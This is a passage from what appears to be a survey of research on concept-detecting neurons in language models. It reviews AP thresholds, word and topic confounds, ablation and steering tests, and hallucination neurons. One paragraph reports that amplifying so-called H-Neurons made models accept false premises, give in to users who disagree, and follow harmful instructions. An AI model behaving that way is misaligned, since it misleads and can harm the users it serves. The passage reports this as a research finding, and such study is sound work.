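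In RoBERTa-Large, almost every sense concept had a unit with an AP above 0.90. The best scores for homograph concepts varied much more, and many of these concepts had no unit that detected them. Some of this spread may come from the sets, because the chance level of AP depends on the share of positives, which could differ widely between sets.

The table shows the share of concepts for which at least one unit passed the threshold. The last model is RoBERTa-Large after further training on a test of logical inference.

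| Model | Sense concepts, AP ≥ 0.997 (%) | Homograph concepts, AP ≥ 0.985 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| DistilBERT | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| BERT-Large | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| XLM | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large (inference) | 17.9 | 4.0 |

The two columns use different thresholds because Suau and colleagues chose each separately to match the models' benchmark results. The homograph threshold is lower. Raising it to 0.997 could only reduce the homograph figures or leave them unchanged, so the table understates the advantage of sense concepts in the larger models.

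It also makes the exceptions hard to interpret. In BERT-Base, DistilBERT and RoBERTa-Base, the percentage is higher for homograph concepts than for sense concepts (5.7% versus 1.0% in BERT-Base). The lower threshold alone could produce this reversal. The numbers are also small, since 5.7% is only 17 homograph concepts.

The location of the passing units also suggests that many of them detect words. With a threshold of 0.95 for both groups, units for sense concepts were most common in the early layers, especially in GPT-2 Large. Units for homograph concepts were spread across the layers, with few in the first blocks. A model can recognise a word immediately, without context, but it needs information from the rest of the sentence to tell two senses apart.

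Even so, the units that scored well on sense concepts were not all word detectors. Suau and colleagues scored RoBERTa-Large's units for "chair" as a professorship in two ways, once against sentences without the word and once against sentences that used it for the furniture. A unit that responded only to the word "chair" would score at chance against the furniture sentences. The overlap between the top 1% of units from each scoring was 0.575, so about 73% of the units in either set were also in the other. For "suspension", in the sense of a temporary stop, about 69% were shared.

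But these are the top 2,200 or so units for each concept, far more than the handful that pass a strict threshold. Suau and colleagues also ranked all the units again for each set. A more direct test would be to score the single best unit from a sense set against the homograph negatives.

Passing the harder test doesn't prove that a unit detects a meaning either. Sentences about professorships mention universities more often than sentences about furniture do, so a unit that responds to academic vocabulary could separate the two senses of "chair" without distinguishing them at the word itself. Homograph negatives rule out the keyword as the explanation for a unit's success, but they make topic a more plausible explanation.

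### Neurons for words, phrases and positions

Language models contain neurons that detect particular words. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in the MLP layers of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so the researchers didn't have to choose a cut-off for calling a neuron active. They counted a neuron as a token detector if, for some group of one to five tokens, it was active at least 95% of the time that each token occurred and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

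The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of its layers. These made up only about 0.2% of its neurons but together covered more than 10,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. A search for the best neuron needs to find only one detector per keyword. Most detectors covered several forms of one word, such as "school", "schools" and "schooling", so they would still work if a concept set varied the form of its keyword. Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens, so a set phrase can be a confound too.

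They also examined what these neurons add to the token's vector. One "school" neuron made "district", "boy" and "girl" more likely as the next word, and "school" itself less likely. More than 80% of token detectors made the tokens that activated them less likely. Forcing on a neuron with a perfect score for the concept "school" could therefore make the model less likely to write that word.

Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and whether the neuron was active:

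I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

The sum runs over the T = 2,048 positions, where f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p and f is how often it is active overall. If position makes no difference, f_p always equals f and the result is zero. The researchers selected neurons above 0.05 and checked their behaviour on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. In all three kinds of text, some were active only before or only after a certain position. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer were each active over a different set of position ranges, and together they covered every position. In the larger models, neuron activity followed position less exactly.

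With max pooling, a positional neuron can act as a detector of sentence length. Suppose a neuron is active only after the thirtieth token, and 90% of the positive examples but only 10% of the negatives are longer than that. Its AUROC would be 0.90 whatever the concept. This matters most when the positives and negatives come from different sources, because typical sentence length often differs between sources.

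### Separating word form from meaning

In April 2026, a study compared the effects of word form and meaning directly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have marked the sense of each word. They paired sentences so that the words and the meanings varied separately, as in these invented examples:

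| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | The plant makes engines / The plant closed in May | The plant makes engines / The plant needs water |
| Different words | The plant makes engines / The factory closed in May | The plant makes engines / The violin sounds flat |

They recorded the MLP activations at the target word and calculated how similar they were within each pair. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. They expressed the difference as a ratio:

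R = (similarity with only the word shared − similarity with only the meaning shared) / (similarity with both shared − similarity with neither shared)

A positive R means a shared word contributes more to similarity than a shared meaning does. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, and R was 0.45. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

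Some of this effect comes directly from the input. In GPT-2, the token vectors already give an R of 0.71 before the first layer. R rises to 0.74 in the first layer and is below 0.71 in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, R is below its starting value even in the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue from the first-layer rise in GPT-2 that the model amplifies the effect, but the rise is small, and the results fit a simpler account in which word identity enters with the input and fades as the model adds context.

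Their analysis of single neurons bears more directly on expert labels. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its average activations for the two senses by the spread within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In the four models with full results by layer, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

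Even that may be an overestimate for some words. Each sense had 5 to 15 sentences, about 10 on average. An unrelated neuron would exceed 2 by chance about 0.03% of the time with 10 sentences per sense, but about 1.3% of the time with 5.

They also looked, without using the sense labels, for form detectors, which are the neurons most consistently and specifically active for a given word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. Selecting for consistency somewhat favours this result, because a neuron whose activity changed with the sense would be less consistent. But with ten sentences per sense, a neuron with no real preference would still exceed 0.5 by chance more than a quarter of the time, so 67.3% is close to what one would expect if almost none of the form detectors distinguished the senses.

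The division between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons is less clear when they are tested in groups. A probe trained on the sense-selective neurons identified the right sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the sense-blind neurons and 68.9% for random ones. Ait Hou and Hwa seem to have chosen the groups using the same sentences they used for the probe, which would raise the sense-selective score and push the sense-blind score below chance. In a separate test on 20 nouns from Wikipedia, accuracy was 89.8% with the most sense-selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% with all neurons, and still 83.6% with the sense-blind neurons. Many neurons that are poor at telling senses apart individually can evidently do it well together.

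In GPT-2, replacing the activations of the neurons selective for one sense with their average values raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. For the other sense, the changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the result for the first sense is distinguishable from noise.

Ait Hou and Hwa also found this problem in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active for a word did not distinguish its senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features performed about as badly.

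### Labels that change with the dataset

A researcher can test for a known confound, but some confounds are invisible because nearly all the text in a dataset shares them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines this problem. It looks at individual coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for the marker that opens the input, a vector often used as a summary of the sentence. For each coordinate, annotators looked for a common pattern in the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most, then did the same with other datasets.

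Many coordinates seemed to encode a clear concept on one dataset and a completely different one on another. Coordinate 221, for example, appeared to have a different meaning in each of three datasets. Annotators found an average of about 2.5 patterns per coordinate across the datasets. The same thing happened with combinations of coordinates, so choosing a different direction in the space did not solve the problem.

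The study gives three causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a coordinate can respond to something broad and still produce a narrow set of top examples. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to resemble each other even if the direction has no simple meaning. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, which is why the study also gave annotators random sets of sentences.

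This evidence applies only partly to expert neurons. The coordinates came from a layer's output rather than from inside an MLP, and the labels were based on ten sentences rather than a score over hundreds. AP uses every sentence in the concept set, including those in the middle of the ranking. But a concept set is also a narrow sample of text, and AP does not measure how a neuron behaves on kinds of text that the set leaves out. The study also found some evidence of directions that kept their meaning across datasets, so the illusion does not affect every label.

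*ExpertLens*, the published version of the work by Fedzechkina and colleagues, gives the most direct reply, describing its expert neurons as stable across models and datasets. The main evidence is that expert sets found with different sentences overlapped by about 0.8. The sentences varied in style, with a ratio of different words to total words of 0.34 for GPT-4's and 0.18 for Mistral's, but this made little difference to which neurons were identified as experts.

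That is good evidence that the choice of sentences does not determine the experts, but weak evidence that the experts detect concepts, because every version of the dataset shared the same confound. The positives for "cat" were sentences written to contain that concept, and the negatives came from the sentences for other concepts, few of which would mention cats. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, a neuron that responds to the word "cat" would reach an AP of 0.95 if no more than about 21 negatives contained it. Such a neuron would appear among the experts in every sample and with every generator. All three generators also received the same two prompts, so the test did not include the kind of change in source that made the BERT labels fail.

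There is better evidence that a neuron detects a concept if it responds to a word only when the concept is present, or still responds to the concept when all the words change. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to "return" only in Go code. Riemenschneider and Frank used translated concept sets to change the words, and any two languages shared about a sixth of a concept's top neurons. A shared keyword cannot easily explain that overlap, although names and numbers often stay the same in translation. The other five-sixths may include many neurons that respond to words in one language.

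### When the category is the problem

Research on factual relations provides another test across languages. It also shows the opposite error, in which researchers miss a detector because they defined the concept badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied the expert search to 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. For each relation, the positive examples were questions about it ("The CEO of NVIDIA is?"), and the negative examples were four times as many questions about other relations. They averaged each neuron's activation over the question, ranked the MLP neurons by AP, and kept the top 3,000 for each relation.

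Liu and colleagues then set these neurons to zero and asked the models about new people, companies and places. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations in Llama 2 7B and 13B, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. They concluded that the neurons respond to the relation itself, because the old and new questions shared no names, only the relation.

But both sets of questions used the same templates, so they also shared wording. A group of neurons that respond to the word "CEO" could explain the result just as well. Liu and colleagues' test with translated questions is more convincing. They found the neurons using English questions, then asked the 7B model the same questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Zeroing the neurons reduced accuracy in nearly every language, though the model already answered many of the Chinese and Japanese questions poorly. Zeroing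 neurons that responded only to English wording should not have had this effect.

They also checked whether neurons that seemed to respond to a relation were responding to the type of subject instead. Every question about a chief executive is about a company, so a neuron for companies could be mistaken for a neuron for the chief-executive relation. They ran a separate search in the 13B model for neurons that respond to types of subject, using neutral prompts such as "Lincoln has a". The chief-executive relation shared many neurons with the concept of a company, but across all the relations and subject types, most neurons were linked to either a relation or a subject type, not both.

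One relation, between a product and the company that makes it, did not fit the pattern well, because zeroing its 3,000 neurons reduced accuracy only moderately. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, traced this to the mix of very different products in the category. When they looked only at cars and their makers, zeroing the neurons had a substantially stronger effect, which showed that the model had neurons for a narrower relation than the one in the benchmark.

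A mixed category lowers a neuron's AP. Suppose a neuron detects questions about car makers perfectly but does not respond to other products, and cars make up 40 of 100 positive examples. With 400 negatives, its AP would be about 0.59 for the whole category and 1 for cars alone. A search with an AP threshold of 0.9 would find no expert for products and companies.

Liu and colleagues found that the sets of 3,000 neurons for the relations "mother" and "father" had 2,053 in common, and suggested that this could be because the questions were about many of the same people. Hirlimann and colleagues tested this explanation and concluded that overlap between relations is a feature of the model's structure, not a result of shared subjects. They also found that the results depend on which internal signal one uses to identify neurons, and that the number of relevant neurons differs between relations,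 so a fixed 3,000 cannot suit all of them.

When researchers find no expert neuron for a category, they can reasonably redraw the category. But if they try cars, phones, drinks and software, they are more likely to find a strong result for one of them by chance. They therefore need to test the new category on examples that were not used to choose it.

### Building negatives that remove a confound

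To remove a confound, a researcher must define it precisely enough to label every sentence for it. This is easy for a keyword, and for length it requires counting tokens. A good concept set contains sentences with both the concept and the confound, only the concept, only the confound, and neither.

The chess sentences from the beginning already contain all four, if the suspected confound is the name of a chess piece. The neuron's overall AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81, conceals very different results for different pairs of groups:

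| Positive examples | Negative examples | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Name a piece | Name no piece | 6 of 6 |
| Name a piece | Name a piece | 5 of 6 |
| Name no piece | Name no piece | 2 of 2 |
| Name no piece | Name a piece | 0 of 2 |

In the first row, the text about chess is also the one with piece names, and a set with ordinary negatives consists almost entirely of such pairs. In the next two rows, either both texts contain piece names or neither does, so the names can't help the neuron. It still gets 7 of 8 pairs right, which suggests that it responds to something about chess beyond the names, though eight pairs are far too few to be sure. In the last row, only the text that isn't about chess contains piece names, and the neuron ranks that text higher in both pairs. With real data, a neuron for chess itself should do well in all four rows, while a neuron that detects only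 piece names would be perfect in the first, at chance in the middle two and at zero in the last.

For a real concept set, the procedure could be:

1. Collect negatives that contain the confound without the concept, such as the keyword in another sense.
2. Collect positives that contain the concept without the confound, using synonyms, descriptions or translations.
3. Match the groups on sentence length and source, so that fixing one confound does not introduce another.
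4. Classify the sentences using only the confound, such as whether the keyword is present or how long the sentence is. If the groups are balanced, this should give an AUROC of 0.5.
5. Score the neuron on each pair of groups separately, because an overall score can hide a failure on a small group.

Homograph concept sets include the first step but not the second, since every sentence in them contains the keyword. They can show that a neuron distinguishes two meanings of "chair", but not that it would respond to a professorship described in other words. Step 3 is often the hardest, because different senses of a word usually occur in texts on different topics. For the professorship sense, useful negatives would include sentences about the chairs in university offices, which keep the word and much of the academic vocabulary.

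Sentences for the difficult groups may be scarce, but this test needs fewer of them than the original search. If a researcher has already chosen the neuron using other data, the test covers only that neuron and needs no correction for several hundred thousand tries. With 50 positives that lack the keyword and 50 negatives that contain it, an unrelated neuron's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. A neuron that responds to the word would score close to 0 and one that responds to the concept close to 1, so these 100 sentences would easily distinguish them.

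## Whether the model uses the neurons that pass

A neuron can respond to the right concept and have no effect on the model's output. Its output weights may be tiny, later layers may not use what it adds, or other neurons may supply the same information. Antverg and Belinkov drew this distinction between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. To test whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output.

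### How interventions test use

There are several ways to change an activation:

- **Ablation** sets it to zero, or to its average over ordinary text.
- **Scaling** multiplies it by a factor, below 1 to weaken the neuron or above 1 to strengthen it.
- **Forcing** fixes it at a value typical of the concept, or shifts it towards that value.
- **Interchange** copies the activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

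Ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron, and forcing tests whether the neuron can influence the output. Their results can differ. If ten neurons carry the same signal, removing one may change nothing even though the model uses all ten. Forcing can create combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary text, so an effect shows that the neuron can change the output but not that it normally does.

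Almost any large intervention damages a model, so the effect of removing the selected neurons should be compared with the effect of removing random ones. Suppose removing 100 high-scoring neurons lowers accuracy on chess questions from 80% to 70%, and removing 100 random neurons lowers it to 72%. Only two of the ten points are specific to the selected neurons. The random sets should contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set, since some layers are more sensitive than others and high-scoring neurons tend to cluster in particular layers. Ideally, the intervention should also change the activations of the random and selected neurons by similar amounts. Zeroing a neuron whose activation is usually 3 is a much bigger change than zeroing one whose activation is usually 0.01.

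Comparing the selected set with one random set is rarely enough. A selected set that was no better than random would still beat every one of five random sets one time in six. Without assumptions about how the random results are distributed, it takes 19 random sets to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

### From a set of neurons to its members

Most interventions change many neurons at once, as in Suau and colleagues' steering experiments. For small changes, the effect on an output y, such as the score the model gives to the word "bird", is roughly a sum over the neurons in the set:

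Δy ≈ Σ g_u Δa_u

Here Δa_u is the change in neuron u's activation and g_u is how much y changes per unit of that activation. Suppose 50 neurons together raise y by 10. Each might contribute 0.2, or five might contribute 3 each, 40 nothing, and the last five −1 each. The total is the same in both cases, so it can't show which neurons deserve the label. If the selected neurons have a larger effect than random sets, they matter more on average, but most of them may still contribute nothing.

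Changing more neurons at once makes it harder to tell what each one contributes, because the effect of one neuron can depend on the others. To support a claim about a single neuron, a researcher has to change it alone or compare the set's effect with and without it.

Forcing a neuron also bypasses whatever normally activates it, so the result depends on what the neuron adds to the token's vector, not on what it responds to. A neuron that responds to airports but promotes the word "bird" would steer text towards birds. A high AP for birds makes this less likely, but in a set of hundreds of neurons, those with the highest AP may not be the ones that steer the text.

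### GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, in the largest early effort to label neurons in language models, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than concept sets. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week", for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on ten text excerpts, five containing tokens that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

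Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked these labels in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fit its explanation and on nothing else. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) with a score of at least 0.8.

For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

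The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit the explanation, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fit it. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity. If we instead treat the neuron as the detector, as in the chess example, precision is 50% and recall is 64%. F1 is 0.56 in both cases.

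The "days of the week" neuron was active in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels do contain information, but they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests. Counting every activation above zero may make the neurons look less specific than they are, since it treats weak and strong activations the same. But it can't explain why 36% of the phrases that fit the explanations produced no activation.

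Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is one in a thousand, the test misses the error 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1, though all of them had high scores.

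The second test was whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in their explanation. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which for years would work like this:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

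They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the right tense and naming capitals. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer or group of layers by GPT-4's score for the explanation, by how well their activations picked out the concept in the test inputs, or at random. They then swapped the activations of the top K% of neurons, with K from 1 to 100, and measured how often the answer changed as expected.

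Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the explanations to decide which weights to edit might as well choose at random.

The ranking by activation is more relevant to expert neurons because it favours neurons that are highly active on the concept and less active elsewhere, which is close to what AP measures. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons in this ranking produced about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. This supports the idea that high-scoring neurons are more likely to matter, although 20% of a layer is about 1,280 neurons and the ranking used the test inputs. In the middle and later layers, swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers.

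Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour. This test is demanding, because swapping a neuron that contributes 2% of the evidence for a year will almost never change the answer. A neuron that detects years in general might also have the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping one value for the other would do nothing even if the model relies on that neuron to recognise a year. The result is evidence against one neuron controlling the concept, but not against neurons making smaller contributions.

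### Sets whose removal does specific damage

The most striking ablation results come from AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*. They adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and selected the units whose responses were most consistently stronger for the sentences. They then set these units to zero and tested ten models on grammar and general language understanding. The table shows scores averaged across three benchmarks and all ten models, calculated from their published results.

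| Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In Llama 2 7B, 0.125% is 163 units, and removing them lowered the model's average from 72.4 to 51.6. Removing 163 random units had no effect, so the drop depended on which units were removed.

It is less clear that these units are specific to language. They respond less to equations and computer code, but a language model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that without the units, a model can't understand its input well enough to do anything. Removing units that were vital to all of the model's processing would have the same effect. The units are coordinates of each block's output, not MLP neurons. The random sets did not match the selected ones layer by layer.

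The same method worked much less well for narrower abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for units that track other people's beliefs by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing 1% of units lowered the average score on mathematics problems from 37.5 to 34.3 when they were reasoning units and to 35.7 when they were random units. The average score on questions about beliefs fell from 64.9 to 60.0 when belief units were removed and to 60.1 when random units were removed.

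A few models showed specific damage, such as Mistral 7B on false beliefs. But in Qwen2.5 3B, removing random units did far more harm than removing belief units (53.5 compared with 66.8). The search for belief units used only ten stories of each kind, so it probably found many of them by chance.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* tested three models that accept both sound and text. For each of 24 labels, such as "angry" or "dog", the study selected the MLP neurons whose average activation for that label most exceeded their average for the other labels. It did this once with recordings and once with written descriptions, and kept the neurons selected both times.

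The researchers then set more and more of these neurons to zero and noted when accuracy first fell by more than 10% and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to fail after they removed 1,618 emotion neurons, while recognition of animals, speakers' gender and languages held up until they had removed 71,812. They had to remove many more random neurons to damage emotion recognition by a comparable amount. The target task failed first in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, although one of those ten results, for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, held in only 39% of resamplings of the test data.

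This is better evidence than a drop in one score because the damage was largely confined to the relevant task. The label's wording is also unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers found largely the same neurons when they replaced the label with a synonym, such as "furious" for "angry".

The study's forcing experiments used only text to decide how to change the neurons, then measured what the model recognised in sound. A label counted as a success if changing its neurons made the model give that answer well above the rate for five random sets of equal size (about 2.3 standard deviations above, before correction for 72 comparisons). This happened for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In the most striking case, steering the "happy" neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni describe every silent recording as "happy", compared with 20% without steering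 and 45% with the most effective random set.

As with Probeless, some of this advantage may come from the size of the changes, because the intervention shifts neurons by the same kind of difference used to select them. Most of the random sets also matched the selected sets only in number of neurons. But when the researchers repeated the test with layer-matched random sets for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the selected neurons still outperformed the random ones for all five labels.

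### Why layers matter and stability is not enough

Matching by layer can completely change a conclusion, as a July 2026 audit shows. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared methods for ranking the parts of a model by importance. Each part was a row of an attention or MLP weight matrix, which produces one number. They removed the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest and measured perplexity. If the ranking is right, perplexity should rise only modestly.

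The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Mean activation ranks rows by the average size of their output, and Wanda combines the sizes of a row's weights and inputs. Integrated gradients and LRP trace the model's predictions back to the rows that contributed to them, and the consensus method averages their rankings. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128.

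| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but it put rows that the model needs near the bottom. This weakens the argument that expert neurons must be meaningful because the same ones are selected from different samples, since a method can make the same mistakes each time. The audit doesn't show that AP does this. The audit measured importance for predicting text in general, and a neuron could detect chess without mattering much for ordinary text.

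Eswar and colleagues also used a control for layers, which removed as many rows from each layer as the method being tested but chose them at random within the layer. With 30% of rows removed, perplexity was 830 for LRP and only 459 for its layer-matched control. LRP had found layers that could spare many rows, but its choice of rows within them was no better than random. Integrated gradients passed the same check, with a perplexity of 98 compared with 1,301 for its control. Removing rows at random from the whole model gave a perplexity of 762,286, so that comparison alone would have made both methods look successful.

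### When forcing the neurons changes little

Kojima and colleagues got models to switch languages by forcing 2,000 language neurons, but their main experiments gave the models no prompt. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose and forced neurons in the same way, but under more realistic conditions. They took four models trained to follow instructions, told them which language to use, and counted how often they answered in the wrong one.

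Xie and colleagues report that wrong-language answers fell by an average of only 0.83 percentage points, although the 48 results in their table show an average drop of about 2.5 points, most of which comes from BLOOMZ in Japanese. BLOOMZ's rate of wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% for Japanese questions but rose from 13% to 34% for Indonesian summaries. Several models rarely used the wrong language to begin with, so the average includes many cases with little room to improve.

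The neurons usually did influence the model. In an analysis of Llama 2 7B, forcing them mostly made Japanese tokens more likely, but often not enough to make one the most likely token. The model always wrote its most likely token, so in those cases the language stayed the same. Unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a set of neurons, and token probabilities are a more sensitive measure.

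Xie and colleagues found that the intervention also changed the meaning of answers, even when the language stayed the same. On Japanese questions, the content of Llama 3 8B's answers moved closer to the reference answer in 19% of cases and further away in 18%. Overwriting any 2,000 activations is likely to cause some change, and a comparison with random neurons would show how much of it is specific to these neurons.

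*Psychological Concept Neurons* found a similar gap for personality traits. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B statements from a questionnaire and tried to make it assign them to the wrong trait. They raised the top 30% of neurons for the wrong trait to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait. They lowered the neurons for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements.

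Doing this in layer 16 switched the output of a probe on the same layer to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the intervention directly changed what the probe was reading. Changing the model's own answers was much harder. With 30% of neurons changed across the whole model, the success rate reached roughly 50% at best, and many answers switched to extraversion instead of the intended trait. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the answers.

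The study reports no comparison with random neurons for these interventions, so even the 50% is hard to interpret. Overwriting 30% of a model's MLP neurons with extreme values is likely to change its answers whichever neurons one picks.

### Hallucination neurons

Most of these problems arise in recent studies of "hallucination neurons". A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse probe on MLP neurons to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was false. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, and these made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models.

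In Gemma 3 4B, the probe on H-Neurons identified false answers to general trivia questions from TriviaQA with 76.9% accuracy. A probe on the same number of random neurons reached 62.0%. H-Neurons did better than random ones in 23 of 24 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%.

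Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more willing to accept false premises, trust misleading information, give in when a user disagreed, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons cause "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

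*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested the effect on hallucination directly, in three models with 200 new questions per subject area. Setting the neurons to zero increased the rate of hallucination by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). Setting random neurons to zero also had almost no effect. The study describes H-Neurons as diagnostic markers of hallucination rather than a means of controlling it, and suggests that many other neurons also contribute to the tendency to hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the results on compliance, which is a different behaviour, but it weakens the case for calling these "hallucination neurons".

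Cavus, Sabu and colleagues ran a more detailed re-test in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each model answered every question from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches) ten times. For each model, they kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and trained sparse probes to tell the two groups apart.

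Detection held up. The probes selected between two and nine neurons out of 348,160, with these AUROCs on new questions:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.612 |

Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA and BioASQ results are not comparable to the original ones, though they describe theirs as stronger. They measured how far AUROC exceeded 0.5, while Gao and colleagues measured how far accuracy exceeded that of random neurons. Leaving out the questions that a model only sometimes gets right also makes the task easier. Since each label applies to a whole question, the neurons may detect hard questions rather than false answers.

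Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics, to find out whether these particular neurons were special:

1. Do other neurons, outside the selected set, have nearly the same activations?
2. Does the probe select the same neurons when trained on resampled data?
3. Does a probe that spreads its weight over many neurons rank the same ones highest?
4. Does changing the neurons affect the model more than changing random neurons from the same layers?
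5. Do the same neurons turn up for other question sets and in the other model?

The first three concern a known weakness of sparse probes. A Lasso-type penalty charges for the total size of the weights. If two neurons have almost identical activations, it costs the same to put all the weight on either one or to split it between them, so small accidents in the data decide which one the probe keeps. The results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that this happened often. (For TriviaQA, they come from a repeat of the experiment that selected ten neurons.)

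| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a close correlate outside the set | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also ranked highest by the other kind of probe | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

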